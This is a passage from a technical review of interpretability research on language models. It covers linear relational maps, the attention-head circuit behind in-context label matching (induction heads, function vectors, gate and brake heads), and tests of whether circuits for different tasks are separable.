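The original method also scores only the first token of an object. It therefore cannot distinguish "Bill Gates" from "Bill of Rights", as Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) point out in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*. They averaged over all of an object's tokens and took the object vector from an earlier layer. They then inverted the map to turn an object such as "France" into a direction in the subject vectors that means "located in France". Used as classifiers on Llama2-7b, these directions identified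 the right object 81% of the time, compared with 73% for a standard linear classifier trained on the same activations. Swapping one direction for another changed the network's preferred answer 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the classifier's directions. Chanin and colleagues had to exclude one-to-one relations such as capitals, because each object has only one subject, which leaves none for testing.

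A low faithfulness score may also reflect how the map was estimated. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to reproduce a network's probabilities for a short list of answers. Their "subjects" were whole sentences, and the questions were about a sentence's language, its tense, whether it is true and whether it expresses an opinion. The classifier's only input was the network's representation of the sentence, without the question.

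For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier scored 0.98 out of 1 at reproducing the network's answers about language. It also did well on tense and truth, both in Llama and in Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from Google. The Jacobian method came close to the classifier only on truth, so it missed some linear relations. The same limitation may explain some of the failures from 2023.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the older method because it required a different prompt, which in two cases biased the network heavily towards one or two answers. The classifier also learns from thousands of sentences, so it can pick up information that the network itself does not use, whereas a Jacobian comes from the network's own computation. The lists contained at most 20 answers, so the result does not cover the hard cases with hundreds of possible names.

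Valer and colleagues also qualify the earlier finding that wording makes little difference. When they replaced the answers "True" and "False" with "Yes" and "No" or "Valid" and "Invalid", Llama's scores barely changed, but Gemma's changed substantially, especially in the early layers.

### One map for several relations

Forty-seven matrices of 16.8 million entries contain about 788 million numbers in total. If each relation had its own separate function, there would be little reason to expect the functions to overlap much. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested for overlap by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation.

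Most maps worked best on their own relation, but many also worked on others. Maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree or a personality trait were interchangeable, scoring around 65% in every combination. The map for occupations did better on traits than the map built from traits. Relations whose answer is a country formed another such group. Some overlaps were coincidences of spelling. The map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because "brightest" often begins with the same token as "bright".

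Christ and colleagues conclude that a map extracts a broad property, such as gender or country, rather than encoding one particular relation. Many of the maps lack specificity, in the sense used for masks.

They then compressed the whole collection. Their compressed model, a tensor network, takes a vector that stands for the relation and produces the matrix for it. It first projects the subject, relation and object vectors down to a few dimensions, and a small three-way table of numbers then combines them. If d is the length of the language model's vectors and p, q and r are the three reduced lengths, the number of parameters is

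d(p + q + r) + pqr.

With d = 4,096 and reduced lengths of 50, 8 and 50, one of the combinations Christ and colleagues tried, this comes to about 462,000 parameters. They kept the language model frozen and trained the compressed model on correct answers. Versions with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than the 47 separate Jacobian maps, which averaged 41%.

These versions had the advantage of training directly on the answers, while each Jacobian map used eight examples. The advantage was modest on new subjects. In an extended set of 79 relations, the compressed model averaged 42% on subjects it had not seen, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common answer. It produced good maps for new relations only when they closely resembled one it had trained on. The exception was arithmetic relations such as "plus 6", where it averaged 96% on operations it had not seen.

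Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tested what each part of these maps contributes. They used OLMo-3-7B, an open model in which the map for capitals agrees with the network 87.5% of the time and the map for a person's father 7.5%. On 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12. It still gave 12 correct capitals when they kept its constant but replaced its matrix term with the one from the map for largest cities. The constant alone gave no correct capitals.

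For these relations, the constant determines which relation the map computes, and the matrix extracts the information specific to the subject. Swaps between an athlete's sport and playing position gave similar results. Morphology must work differently, since Xia and Kalita's matrices produced the right forms without a constant. Rohweder and colleagues did not test morphological relations because their method needs named entities as subjects.

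If the matrix mostly reflects the subject, how well a map works should be predictable without mentioning the relation. Rohweder and colleagues used the prompt "France is known for", with other subjects in place of France, to estimate which tokens a subject vector makes the network likely to produce. They then checked how highly this estimate ranked the answer the network gave when asked about the relation. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with the maps' faithfulness at 0.74. A country's capital ranked high in the estimate, while a person's father did not.

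This changes the interpretation of the 2023 result, in which Hernandez and colleagues described some relations as linear and others as not. On the newer account, a relation looks linear when its answers are already prominent in the subject vectors. The evidence is a correlation, which is weaker in other models (0.43 in GPT-J) and fails in extreme cases. For example, a map can get gender right with only two answers to choose between, even though no name is "known for" its gender. How often a subject and object appear together in the training text also helps predict faithfulness, as Merullo and colleagues had found earlier, but in OLMo it is a weaker predictor than the prompt.

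Rohweder and colleagues also found problems in the dataset. For 54 of the 91 people in the relation about where someone studied, the network's first token is "University", so a map counts as faithful if it outputs "University". Other subjects have ambiguous names, such as the star "rho01 Cnc", which evokes machining because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control. Some of the scores from 2023 are therefore too high, and others may be low because the network processed a name in a different sense.

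*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why the subject vectors contain the answers. It studies one-layer transformers that memorise invented facts about N subjects and R relations, and proves that such a network can store every fact if each subject's vector is a combination of R pieces, one for each of its attributes. A small MLP selects the piece that answers the question. The dimension of the vectors only needs to be proportional to R log N, so doubling the number of subjects adds a fixed amount to it. The total number of parameters does not fall much, because every subject still needs its own vector.

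Networks that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on such facts learned this arrangement on their own. In one experiment, the researchers froze the MLP and gave the subjects new vectors, built in the same way from a new set of facts. The MLP retrieved the new facts correctly without further training.

If large language models work similarly, the part that could be separated would be a general selector that serves every relation, not a module for capitals. The capitals themselves would be spread over the vectors of about two hundred countries, along with everything else the network stores about those countries. In a large model, the early layers would have to build these vectors, since names often span several tokens.

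Finding a map takes little time once the language model is trained. Valer and colleagues needed about 30 minutes to compute the Jacobian map for one relation at one layer, and about 40 minutes to train and test their classifier at every layer. But each use of the map requires running the language model's early layers to produce the subject vector.

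## The attention heads that match examples to labels

A language model can follow a mapping that appears only in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. For example, a prompt might contain several restaurant reviews, each marked "foo" or "bar" according to whether the reviewer enjoyed the meal. The model can often mark a new review correctly, although its weights do not change. The sub-function behind this ability finds the examples that resemble the new case and outputs their label. Attention heads are the place to look for it, because only they move information between positions in the prompt.

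### Copying what came next

An attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream. Every position has a key and a value, and the position that receives information has a query. The dot product of the query with each key gives that key's position a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1:

share of position j = e^(score of j) / (sum of e^(score) over all positions).

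The head averages the values using these shares, multiplies the result by fixed weights, and adds it to the stream at the receiving position. The head therefore copies information contained in the values from positions determined by the keys.

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works together with a second head in an earlier layer. In the text "The cat sat. The cat", the earlier head copies the identity of each token into the next position, so the position of "sat" also records that the previous token was "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches keys that record "cat" as the preceding token. The head attends to "sat" and copies it, which makes "sat" a more likely next token. This works even for random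 tokens, because the head compares tokens within the prompt rather than relying on a stored table.

In *Attention as a Routing Graph*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) tested GPT-2 Small on 100 prompts of this kind. Switching off about 71 of the links through which heads passed information towards the answer lowered the correct token's score by 4.42, while switching off random links lowered it by 0.09. They acknowledge that part of this gap is because the random links carried less attention. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off every induction head reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on invented token sequences, but a model with 3 billion weights still did better than chance.

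Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning. They considered their evidence strong for small networks without MLPs but only correlational for large ones.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) then found, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, that a few heads carry a summary of the whole task. They gave GPT-J lists of examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and added up the average outputs of ten attention heads at the last token. Adding this sum, called a function vector, to the stream of a prompt without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. The vector works by triggering later layers, which perform the task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads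 with induction heads in 12 language models. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy, while ablating induction heads that were not also function-vector heads did about as little damage as ablating random heads. Some function-vector heads had behaved as induction heads earlier in training.

### One prompt through the circuit

Exact copying cannot label a new review, because that review does not appear earlier in the prompt. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) outlined a solution in which the network gathers information about each example at its label token, and later heads retrieve it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) identifies which heads do this and how they work together. It is a recent preprint, and no independent replication or critique seems to have appeared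 yet.

The experiments used three open language models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers of 32 attention heads. A typical prompt has twelve lines, each with a sentence, an arrow and a label. For example, "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" is labelled "bar", and a sentence about a gorgeous evening is labelled "foo". The last line has a new complaint and ends with the arrow, so the correct next token is "bar".

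At each label, about twenty writer heads in the middle layers attend to the sentence and add its class (complaint or compliment) to the stream. The stream at that position, which Gao and Gao call a slot, then holds both the class and the identity of the label. Heads in later layers take their keys from the class and their values from the label, so they can find a label by its class and copy it.

At the final arrow, two heads write the class of the new sentence in a form that about ninety later "reader" heads can use in their queries. The reader heads then attend to the slots marked as complaints and copy "bar". They resemble induction heads, but match classes instead of tokens. Copier heads in the last six layers turn part of what the reader heads collect into scores for the next token.

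The reader heads favour recent slots, with a difference of 0.5 to 0.85 nats between the first slot and the last. (A difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7.) Two dozen brake heads offset this bias by lowering the score of whichever label came last.

### When the readers stay idle

Most text contains no labelled examples, so a network that always copied a label after an arrow would usually be wrong. Gao and Gao found that retrieval depends on whether any label has appeared twice. Qwen gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six.

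Sixteen heads in the early layers detect repeated labels, and other heads pool their output into a single direction, the gate, in the stream at the final arrow. When no label has repeated, the readers favour no label and put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, known as the attention sink. They can't leave attention unused because attention shares must add up to 1.

The gate works mainly by lowering the sink's score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives two matching slots a score of 2 each, two other slots 0 each and the sink 4. Leaving out all other tokens, the matching slots receive

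2e² / (2e² + 2 + e⁴) = 21%

of the attention. If the gate lowers the sink's score to 1, their share rises to 76%, although nothing about the slots has changed.

A formula of this type, with two adjustable constants per head, reproduced the attention of 127 of 140 heads to within 0.1 on twelve-example prompts. With the same constants, it overestimated attention to the matching slots on eighteen-example prompts. Each head seems to give the matching slots a roughly fixed total amount of attention, so additional slots only divide that total further.

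### Swapping one sentence or one label

The evidence for this account comes from pairs of prompts that differ in only one place. Gao and Gao run the network on both prompts, copy selected activations from one run into the other, and measure the change in the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 nats means that the network assigns the correct label about seven times the probability of the other.

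Exchanging "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt moved the margin by −7.18 nats. Copying only the values at the label tokens in layers 21–29 reproduced 86% of this change. In the eight reader heads with the sharpest attention, copying only the values moved the margin by −2.16 nats, while copying the keys moved it by 0.56 nats in the opposite direction. The values therefore carry the label's identity.

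Changing a sentence had the reverse pattern. Replacing a compliment before "foo" with a complaint moved the margin on six-example prompts by −2.87 nats. Copying the keys at the label tokens reproduced −2.35 of this. For the eight readers, the keys contributed −0.55 and the values 0.10. When Gao and Gao, as a control, replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length, the margin moved by 0.08 nats, so the keys seem to carry the sentence's class and not its other details.

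They also compared their chosen heads with random heads from the same layers, using new prompts to test the groups of readers and brakes.

| Intervention in Qwen3-4B | Change in margin | Same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate 20 readers | −0.74 | +0.02 |
| Ablate 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 |
| Copy the outputs of the two query heads from a prompt with the other class of query | −0.53 | less than 0.05 either way |

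The full margin on twelve-example prompts was only 0.68 nats, so the twenty reader heads account for about all of it. Removing the components that reduce the margin roughly triples it.

The evidence for the gate is less complete. Adding its direction to prompts without repeated labels lowered the sink's score, relative to the matching slots, by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three readers, while random directions changed it by at most 0.2 nats. Ablating the sixteen repeat detectors removed only about half of the difference in the gate signal between prompts with and without repeats, and Gao and Gao do not know where the other half comes from. In SmolLM3 and Llama, ablating the detectors changed the gate signal as expected but did not reliably stop retrieval. Gao and Gao attribute this to other information that the same heads carry, which suggests that these heads do more than detect repeats.

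### Many weak heads

No single reader is necessary. Ablating one did at most 0.09 nats of damage, and no head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. When Gao and Gao replaced the new sentence at the end of the prompt with one of the other class, it took 14 heads to account for half of the direct change in the answer and 46 to account for 80%.

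The weakness of each head's output seems to explain only part of why the network uses so many readers. The argument for this explanation is that a single reader can already distinguish the classes in its attention. If weakness were the only reason, amplifying a few readers should make up for removing the rest. Ablating seventeen of the twenty main readers increased the loss by 0.89 nats on prompts with rare words as labels. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reduced that increase only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying it by eight gave a worse result. The other readers evidently supply information that these three lack. It is still unclear why training spreads the work across so many heads.

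To test whether the named heads were sufficient, Gao and Gao kept them and the late MLPs, and replaced the output of every other head at the final arrow. Their first full list of 79 heads preserved 49% to 77% of the margin, depending on the labels and the replacement. They then added 110 heads found using labels with meanings, such as "animal" and "food". With all 189, about a sixth of the network's heads, the margin on symbol labels such as "foo" and "bar" rose to 1.44 nats, compared with 0.55 in the full network. With a random set of 189 heads, the margin was slightly below zero.

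This is good evidence that the named heads can retrieve the label, but "named heads alone" overstates the test, because all the heads still operated at every earlier position, where the network reads the sentences and builds the slots. The result also overshoots the original behaviour, because many of the excluded late heads act as further brakes. Finally, the result depends on the replacement activations. When Gao and Gao used average activations from ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random heads or none at all. The named heads did better than random ones only when the replacements were averages or samples from closely matched prompts.

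There is clearer evidence that the whole set is necessary. In Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, ablating the same 189 heads at the final arrow reduced performance with symbol labels by 0.61 nats, and ablating every head there reduced it by 0.60. Gao and Gao did not report how these ablations affect unrelated abilities, so it is unknown how specific the set is to matching examples to labels.

The parts also appear in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, though the heads that fill each role differ between model families. With meaningful labels, about half of the margin came from the meaning of the words and did not pass through the circuit. The account covers sorting short sentences into two classes, and other in-context tasks may work differently. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) reports that in Gemma-2 2B the representations of later examples include information from earlier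 ones, and that the required connections vary between tasks.

### Setting the weights by hand

If the account is right, it should be possible to build a working copy. Gao and Gao first wrote the weights of a three-layer, attention-only transformer by hand. They divided its residual stream into separate blocks for the sentence's class, the label's identity, the position, the token type, the repeat flag, the gate, the slot's key and the query.

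In the first layer, writer heads copy each sentence's class to its label token and the new sentence's class to the final arrow. Another head flags any label that has appeared before. In the second layer, a single head averages these flags and writes the result into the gate block at the arrow. In the third layer, reader heads combine the gate and the new sentence's class in their queries. They compare these with the slots' keys and one fixed key at the sink, then copy the labels from the matching slots.

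| Hand-built network | Margin in nats |
|---|---|
| Labels repeat | 0.83 |
| Labels repeat, repeat detector removed | 0.39 |
| Labels repeat, detector removed, gate signal restored | 0.84 |
| No label repeats | 0.24 |
| No label repeats, gate signal added | 0.73 |
| Writers removed | 0.00 |

Removing the repeat detector increased the share of the readers' attention that went to the sink from 2% to 54%. When Gao and Gao limited the output of each reader, the margin grew from 0.16 nats with one reader to 2.53 nats with twenty.

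The hand-built network proves that these parts, connected in this way, are enough to retrieve labels and to switch retrieval on and off. It does not show that training would produce them. It has no brakes, and it also has an easier task than Qwen. Its writers are in the first layer, so the class of each sentence has to be present in the input, whereas Qwen has to work out the class from the words.

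### Growing the circuit from scratch

The second reconstruction was a transformer with 3.4 million weights, less than a thousandth the size of Qwen3-4B. It had four layers with eight attention heads each, and Gao and Gao trained it from random weights on an artificial version of the task. Each of the task's 48 words belongs to two of eight hidden classes. Each sentence has three words that share exactly one class, and that class determines the label. The labels change with every prompt, so the network cannot memorise them. Each prompt contains two to six examples and a new sentence.

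Gao and Gao trained three copies of a small network on prompts with repeated labels and three on a mixture of prompts with and without repeats. All six learned the task abruptly, between 8,000 and 30,000 training steps, and reached margins of about 10 nats. Swapping the contents of one slot changed the answer by 7 to 11 nats, which showed that the slots were present. One or two heads in the last layer read the slots, and these were strong enough individually that the network did not need a large population of heads.

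None of the six developed a gate. They performed equally well whether or not a label had repeated, and the direction that should have distinguished the two cases did so barely better than chance.

In both sets of training data, retrieving a label was always correct. A gate could only have interfered with correct answers, so training did not push the network to develop one. Gao and Gao therefore changed the data so that whenever no label repeated among the examples, the correct answer was a random label that did not appear in the prompt. Copying a label from the examples was always wrong in those prompts, and repetition was the only sign that retrieval would work.

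Four of five networks learned this task, and all four had larger margins when labels repeated (8.7 to 9.1 nats) than when they did not (1.8 to 2.3). To test whether an internal signal caused the difference, Gao and Gao pushed the stream along the direction that separated the two cases. In one network, pushing prompts with repeats towards "no repeats" lowered the margin from about 9 nats to 1.1, while a random push of the same size lowered it only to 5.8. The opposite push raised the margin on prompts without repeats from 2.3 to 8.0.

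The results from the other three networks were less clear. In one, the signal convincingly closed the gate but didn't convincingly open it. In another, it only convincingly opened the gate. In the third, neither push had much more effect than a random one. The change in behaviour is consistent across all four networks, but the evidence for a single gate direction is weaker than the margins alone suggest. The experiment still gives a plausible reason why large language models have gates. Most of their training text contains no mapping to retrieve, so copying labels indiscriminately would increase their errors.

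### Training the function directly

The small network shows that ordinary training can produce the lookup without a large language model. Gao and Gao used none of Qwen's weights or activations to train it. Direct training therefore took little compute, but it also did not require finding the circuit first. The circuit did suggest a condition on the training data under which a gate would form.

The small network learned to recognise only eight artificial classes from 48 words, so it does not replace Qwen's ability to sort real sentences, such as recognising a complaint in a sentence it has never seen. That ability depends on the layers before the slots, and the lookup cannot work without it. For example, Qwen never learned to label words by their third letter or by whether they had an even number of letters, however many examples the prompt contained. Those classes were not readily available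 in its activations. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class into the slots and the query by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%. They did not connect either reconstruction to Qwen, so it remains untested whether a separately trained lookup could work with a large network's representations.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) come closer to training only a recovered function. Their network has two attention layers and a final linear layer. It is given a list of random item-label pairs and must output the label of one of the items. If each item is described by D numbers, the network has 28D² weights, or 114,688 when D is 64. They proved that, under idealised conditions, training can only move these weights along 19 directions. In practice, three of those directions formed the whole induction head. One makes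 each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the label of the matching item, and the third outputs that label.

They then trained the network with only these three adjustable numbers, and it learned the task slightly faster than before. Training a recovered function alone can therefore work, at least when someone already knows the function's exact structure and the network performs no other task.

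Strengthening a mechanism in a language model does not necessarily make it more useful. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained language models with up to a billion weights on text that included sequences of 20 random tokens followed by an exact copy, using the same total computation as for models trained on natural text alone. The extra sequences made induction heads more active but barely changed scores on standard benchmarks. On simple tasks like those Todd and colleagues used, the billion-weight model trained only on natural text did best. Ablating the strongest induction heads also reduced its performance the most, so it relied more on its induction heads than the models trained on the repeated sequences did.

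## Whether the circuits of different tasks are separate

Gao and Gao did not report whether unrelated tasks also use the label-matching heads. To find out whether tasks have separate circuits, researchers have to extract circuits for several tasks from one model, remove each circuit in turn, and measure how much the model's performance drops on every task.

### From a pair of prompts to a circuit

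A standard example is indirect object identification, which Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small in 2023. Given "Anna and Ben went to the market, and Ben gave the basket to", the model should continue with "Anna". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes Wang and colleagues' study as one of the first to reverse-engineer a model's behaviour almost completely.

To extract a circuit, the researcher first writes a corrupted prompt, a copy of the original edited just enough to change the right answer. Here, replacing the second "Ben" with "Anna" makes the answer "Ben". The researcher then applies activation patching, the method behind Gao and Gao's prompt swaps, to one component at a time. If copying a component's activation from the corrupted run into the original run makes "Anna" less likely, that component carried information about who received the basket. GPT-2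 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, so testing them all takes 156 extra runs per prompt.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. For each component, it computes

score = (corrupted activation − original activation) · gradient,

where the gradient is the rate at which the log-probability of the correct answer changes with each number in the activation. Suppose a head outputs (2, 1) on the original prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.5, 3). The score is −2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = −1, so patching this head should lower the log-probability of "Anna" by about 1 nat. The second number adds nothing, although the answer is very sensitive to it, because it is the same in both runs.

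A component that does the same job on both prompts therefore scores zero, even if the model depends on it heavily. The choice of corruption also affects the result. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, point out that altering the sentence's template instead of swapping the names can make different heads look necessary.

The researcher then keeps the components that score above some cut-off, such as the top 10%, and gives all the others their activations from the corrupted prompt. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, use a common measure of how much of the behaviour survives:

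faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted).

Each term is a score on the task. If the full model scores 3, the fully corrupted model −3 and the circuit 2.4, faithfulness is 5.4 / 6, or 90%. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the task. It doesn't show whether the same circuit would also be found for addition.

### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks: identifying indirect objects, two-digit addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2.6 to 4 billion weights each.

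For each task, they scored every component on 1,000 examples. The task's circuit consists of the components that scored in the top 10% on at least half of those examples. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of each task. They did this twice, first with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the components, and then with individual MLP neurons.

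They also used two scoring methods. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over five points between the corrupted and original prompts, because a single gradient can be misleadingly close to zero. Relevance patching changes how the gradient passes back through the network.

In the table, consistency is the median share of an example's own circuit that the task's circuit covers. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses from removing the circuit than from removing a random set of the same size, as a share of its normal accuracy. The specificity gap is the damage to a task from removing its own circuit, minus the average damage from removing each of the other five.

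| Parts and scoring method | Consistency | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

When integrated gradients is used to find the circuits, removing another task's heads and MLP blocks harms performance on a task almost exactly as much as removing the task's own. The circuits for different tasks are largely the same, with an average Jaccard index of 0.56 (the number of shared members divided by the number in at least one of the two circuits). Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

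The cut-off partly explains this. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% for an average example contained 20 to 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, whatever the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contained all 28. A model that loses most of its MLP blocks will fail at nearly everything, so ablating these circuits could hardly have had effects specific to one task. The cut-off also leaves few or no MLP blocks outside the circuit for a matched random set, which probably inflates the necessity scores. Relevance patching selected fewer MLP blocks, but ablating its circuits did only slightly more damage than ablating random ones, so there was little damage that could be specific to a task.

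Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into a shared part and the parts exclusive to one task, this time using only components that appeared in every example's circuit. Removing a task's exclusive part generally harmed other tasks about as much as its own. However, removing addition's exclusive part eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Of these larger circuits, addition's came closest to being a module.

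In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads attends mainly to the attention sink, the first token. The other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the task. The shared components look general-purpose, though Li and Subramani did not work out what the MLP blocks do.

### Neurons that change with the example

The neuron circuits are much more specific to their tasks, but far from fully separate. Gemma 2 2B lost all its accuracy on addition when the addition neurons were removed, and 55 to 72% of its accuracy on the three multiple-choice tasks when each task's own neurons were removed. It still lost 26 to 31% of its accuracy on these four tasks when another task's neurons were removed instead.

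The neurons also vary from one example to the next. A task's circuit covers only about 4% of the neurons that matter for a typical example. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a separate network learns in order to reconstruct the residual stream from a few of them at a time. Removing the 256 features that most indirect-object examples shared left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the name differ between examples.

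The features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, although a task needed only a tenth as many features as neurons. So searching along directions instead of neurons, which the toy models of superposition seemed to justify, did not produce stable parts in this case. The evidence comes from one model and one set of autoencoders.

If an example's answer depends mostly on features specific to that example, the function may have no fixed set of parts to cut out. Li and Subramani suggest that researchers might instead define a circuit as a fuzzy set that varies across inputs.

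### Several circuits for one behaviour

The two scoring methods also produced different circuits for the same task in the same model. Their average Jaccard overlap was only 0.23, less than the overlap between integrated-gradient circuits for two different tasks. Results from Shao and colleagues also suggest that attribution doesn't identify a unique circuit. They used scores from a Llama model with 1 billion weights to predict the important components in one with 3 billion. Averaged over circuit sizes and six tasks, the predicted circuits had a faithfulness of 0.44, compared with 0.38 for circuits found by scoring the larger model directly. Their method worked less well on Qwen models.

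Sheng and Fu argue that more than one circuit can preserve the same behaviour. They cite Chen and colleagues, who found several structurally distinct circuits for one task by penalising overlap with those already found. Sheng and Fu's own experiments examine how researchers decide whether two circuits are the same.

Sheng and Fu trained transformers with 416 million weights to write the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Some of the models were dense, and others had most of their weights fixed at zero. In each circuit, they selected the ten attention heads with the most connections. The selections from a dense model and a sparse one had an overlap of 0.666, but most of this overlap came from how the software broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the software took tied heads in the order in which it listed them. When Sheng and Fu broke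 the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits were unchanged.

There is no particular reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same heads, so the low figure isn't surprising. The tie-breaking result shows that a shared listing order can be mistaken for a shared mechanism.

The same models provide some of the best evidence for separable parts. Four of the nine tasks were atomic, meaning they needed a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from proofs of p and of q. The other five required combining rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r" from the same premises. For each combined task, Sheng and Fu identified the components of its circuit that were in none of the matching atomic circuits, and called them bridge nodes.

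In a model with 75% of its weights at zero, removing the bridge nodes lowered accuracy on the combined tasks from 97.5–100% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the atomic tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher. This suggests that the atomic tasks barely depend on the bridge nodes, while at least some of the combined tasks need them. But when Sheng and Fu compared the bridge nodes with the same number of similar nodes from the rest of the circuit, the bridge nodes' advantage varied by task. The model also came from a single training run and had learned only these proofs.

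### How many candidates a search considers

Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, looked for the components that make code models prefer Python. They wrote pairs of prompts showing the same function, one in Python and one in another language. Each prompt ends with a comment naming its language. They measured the preference as the probability of tokens that open the other language's syntax minus the probability of tokens that open Python's. They tested five base models on three alternative languages (Rust, C# and PHP), for a total of 15 settings.

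In each setting, they ablated every component in turn and kept the 12 with the largest effects as candidates. They copied the candidates' activations from the other language's prompt into the Python prompt, then searched for the smallest group that produced 90% of the full set's shift. To pass their specificity test, a circuit had to shift the preference towards the other language, and its shift had to differ significantly from those of 30 random sets of the same size. This requirement is weaker than leaving other tasks intact, and closer to the random control that other researchers use to test necessity.

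Only one of the 15 circuits passed, but six passed when Kumar and colleagues allowed 40 candidates. One of the new circuits, for PHP in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, had only four components and shifted the preference by 1.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. The narrower search had missed it by excluding some of its components before testing them together.

The count of six still overstates how often a preference is confined to a small part of the model. Four of the six circuits shifted the preference by less than 0.07, and one of the two with larger shifts needed 39 of its 40 candidates. The choice of prompts mattered even more. On ordinary code, which rarely ends where the model must choose a language, the measured difference between paired prompts fell from about 1.6 to 0.01, and no circuit passed.

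### Evidence for shared steps and large modules

Overlap between circuits can also be evidence of modularity, if the shared part is a subroutine that several tasks use. Li and Subramani describe two studies that interpret overlap this way. Merullo and colleagues found that 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium's indirect-object circuit were also used in a task about the colours of objects. Mondorf and colleagues (2025) compared the circuits for several ways of editing a string of symbols. Similar operations had overlapping circuits, and circuits combined as sets could represent more complex operations.

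Li and Subramani object that neither study can distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. The objection is reasonable because the circuits for their own unrelated tasks also overlap heavily. It applies less directly to Merullo and colleagues' result, because the common core in Llama was mostly MLP blocks, not heads. Successfully combining circuits is also stronger evidence than overlap alone, because the parts have to work together in a new arrangement.

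Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, did not choose the tasks in advance. They recorded how strongly each neuron in three Qwen2.5 models responded to a range of texts, then sorted the neurons and the texts into matching groups. Their measure of modularity is

(average activation within groups) × (balance of group sizes).

If group k has Uₖ neurons and Sₖ texts, the balance of K groups is K divided by the sum of 1/(UₖSₖ). Six neurons and four texts divided into two equal groups have a balance of 2 / (1/6 + 1/6) = 6. If one group instead has five neurons and three texts, and the other has one of each, the balance is 2 / (1/15 + 1) ≈ 1.9. Without this factor, the search tends to produce one huge group and several tiny ones.

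The groups corresponded to recognisable subjects such as programming, mathematics and writing. With ten groups in the 7-billion-weight model, a simple classifier given only each group's average activation identified a text's category about 75% of the time, compared with 71% for groups from a standard clustering method. But the procedure assigns every neuron to exactly one group, so the groups could not have overlapped. The evidence also comes from activations, which do not show how removing the writing neurons would affect the model's performance on mathematics.

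Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They assembled 46 tasks from four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. In six models with 24 to 123 billion weights, they used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most for each task.

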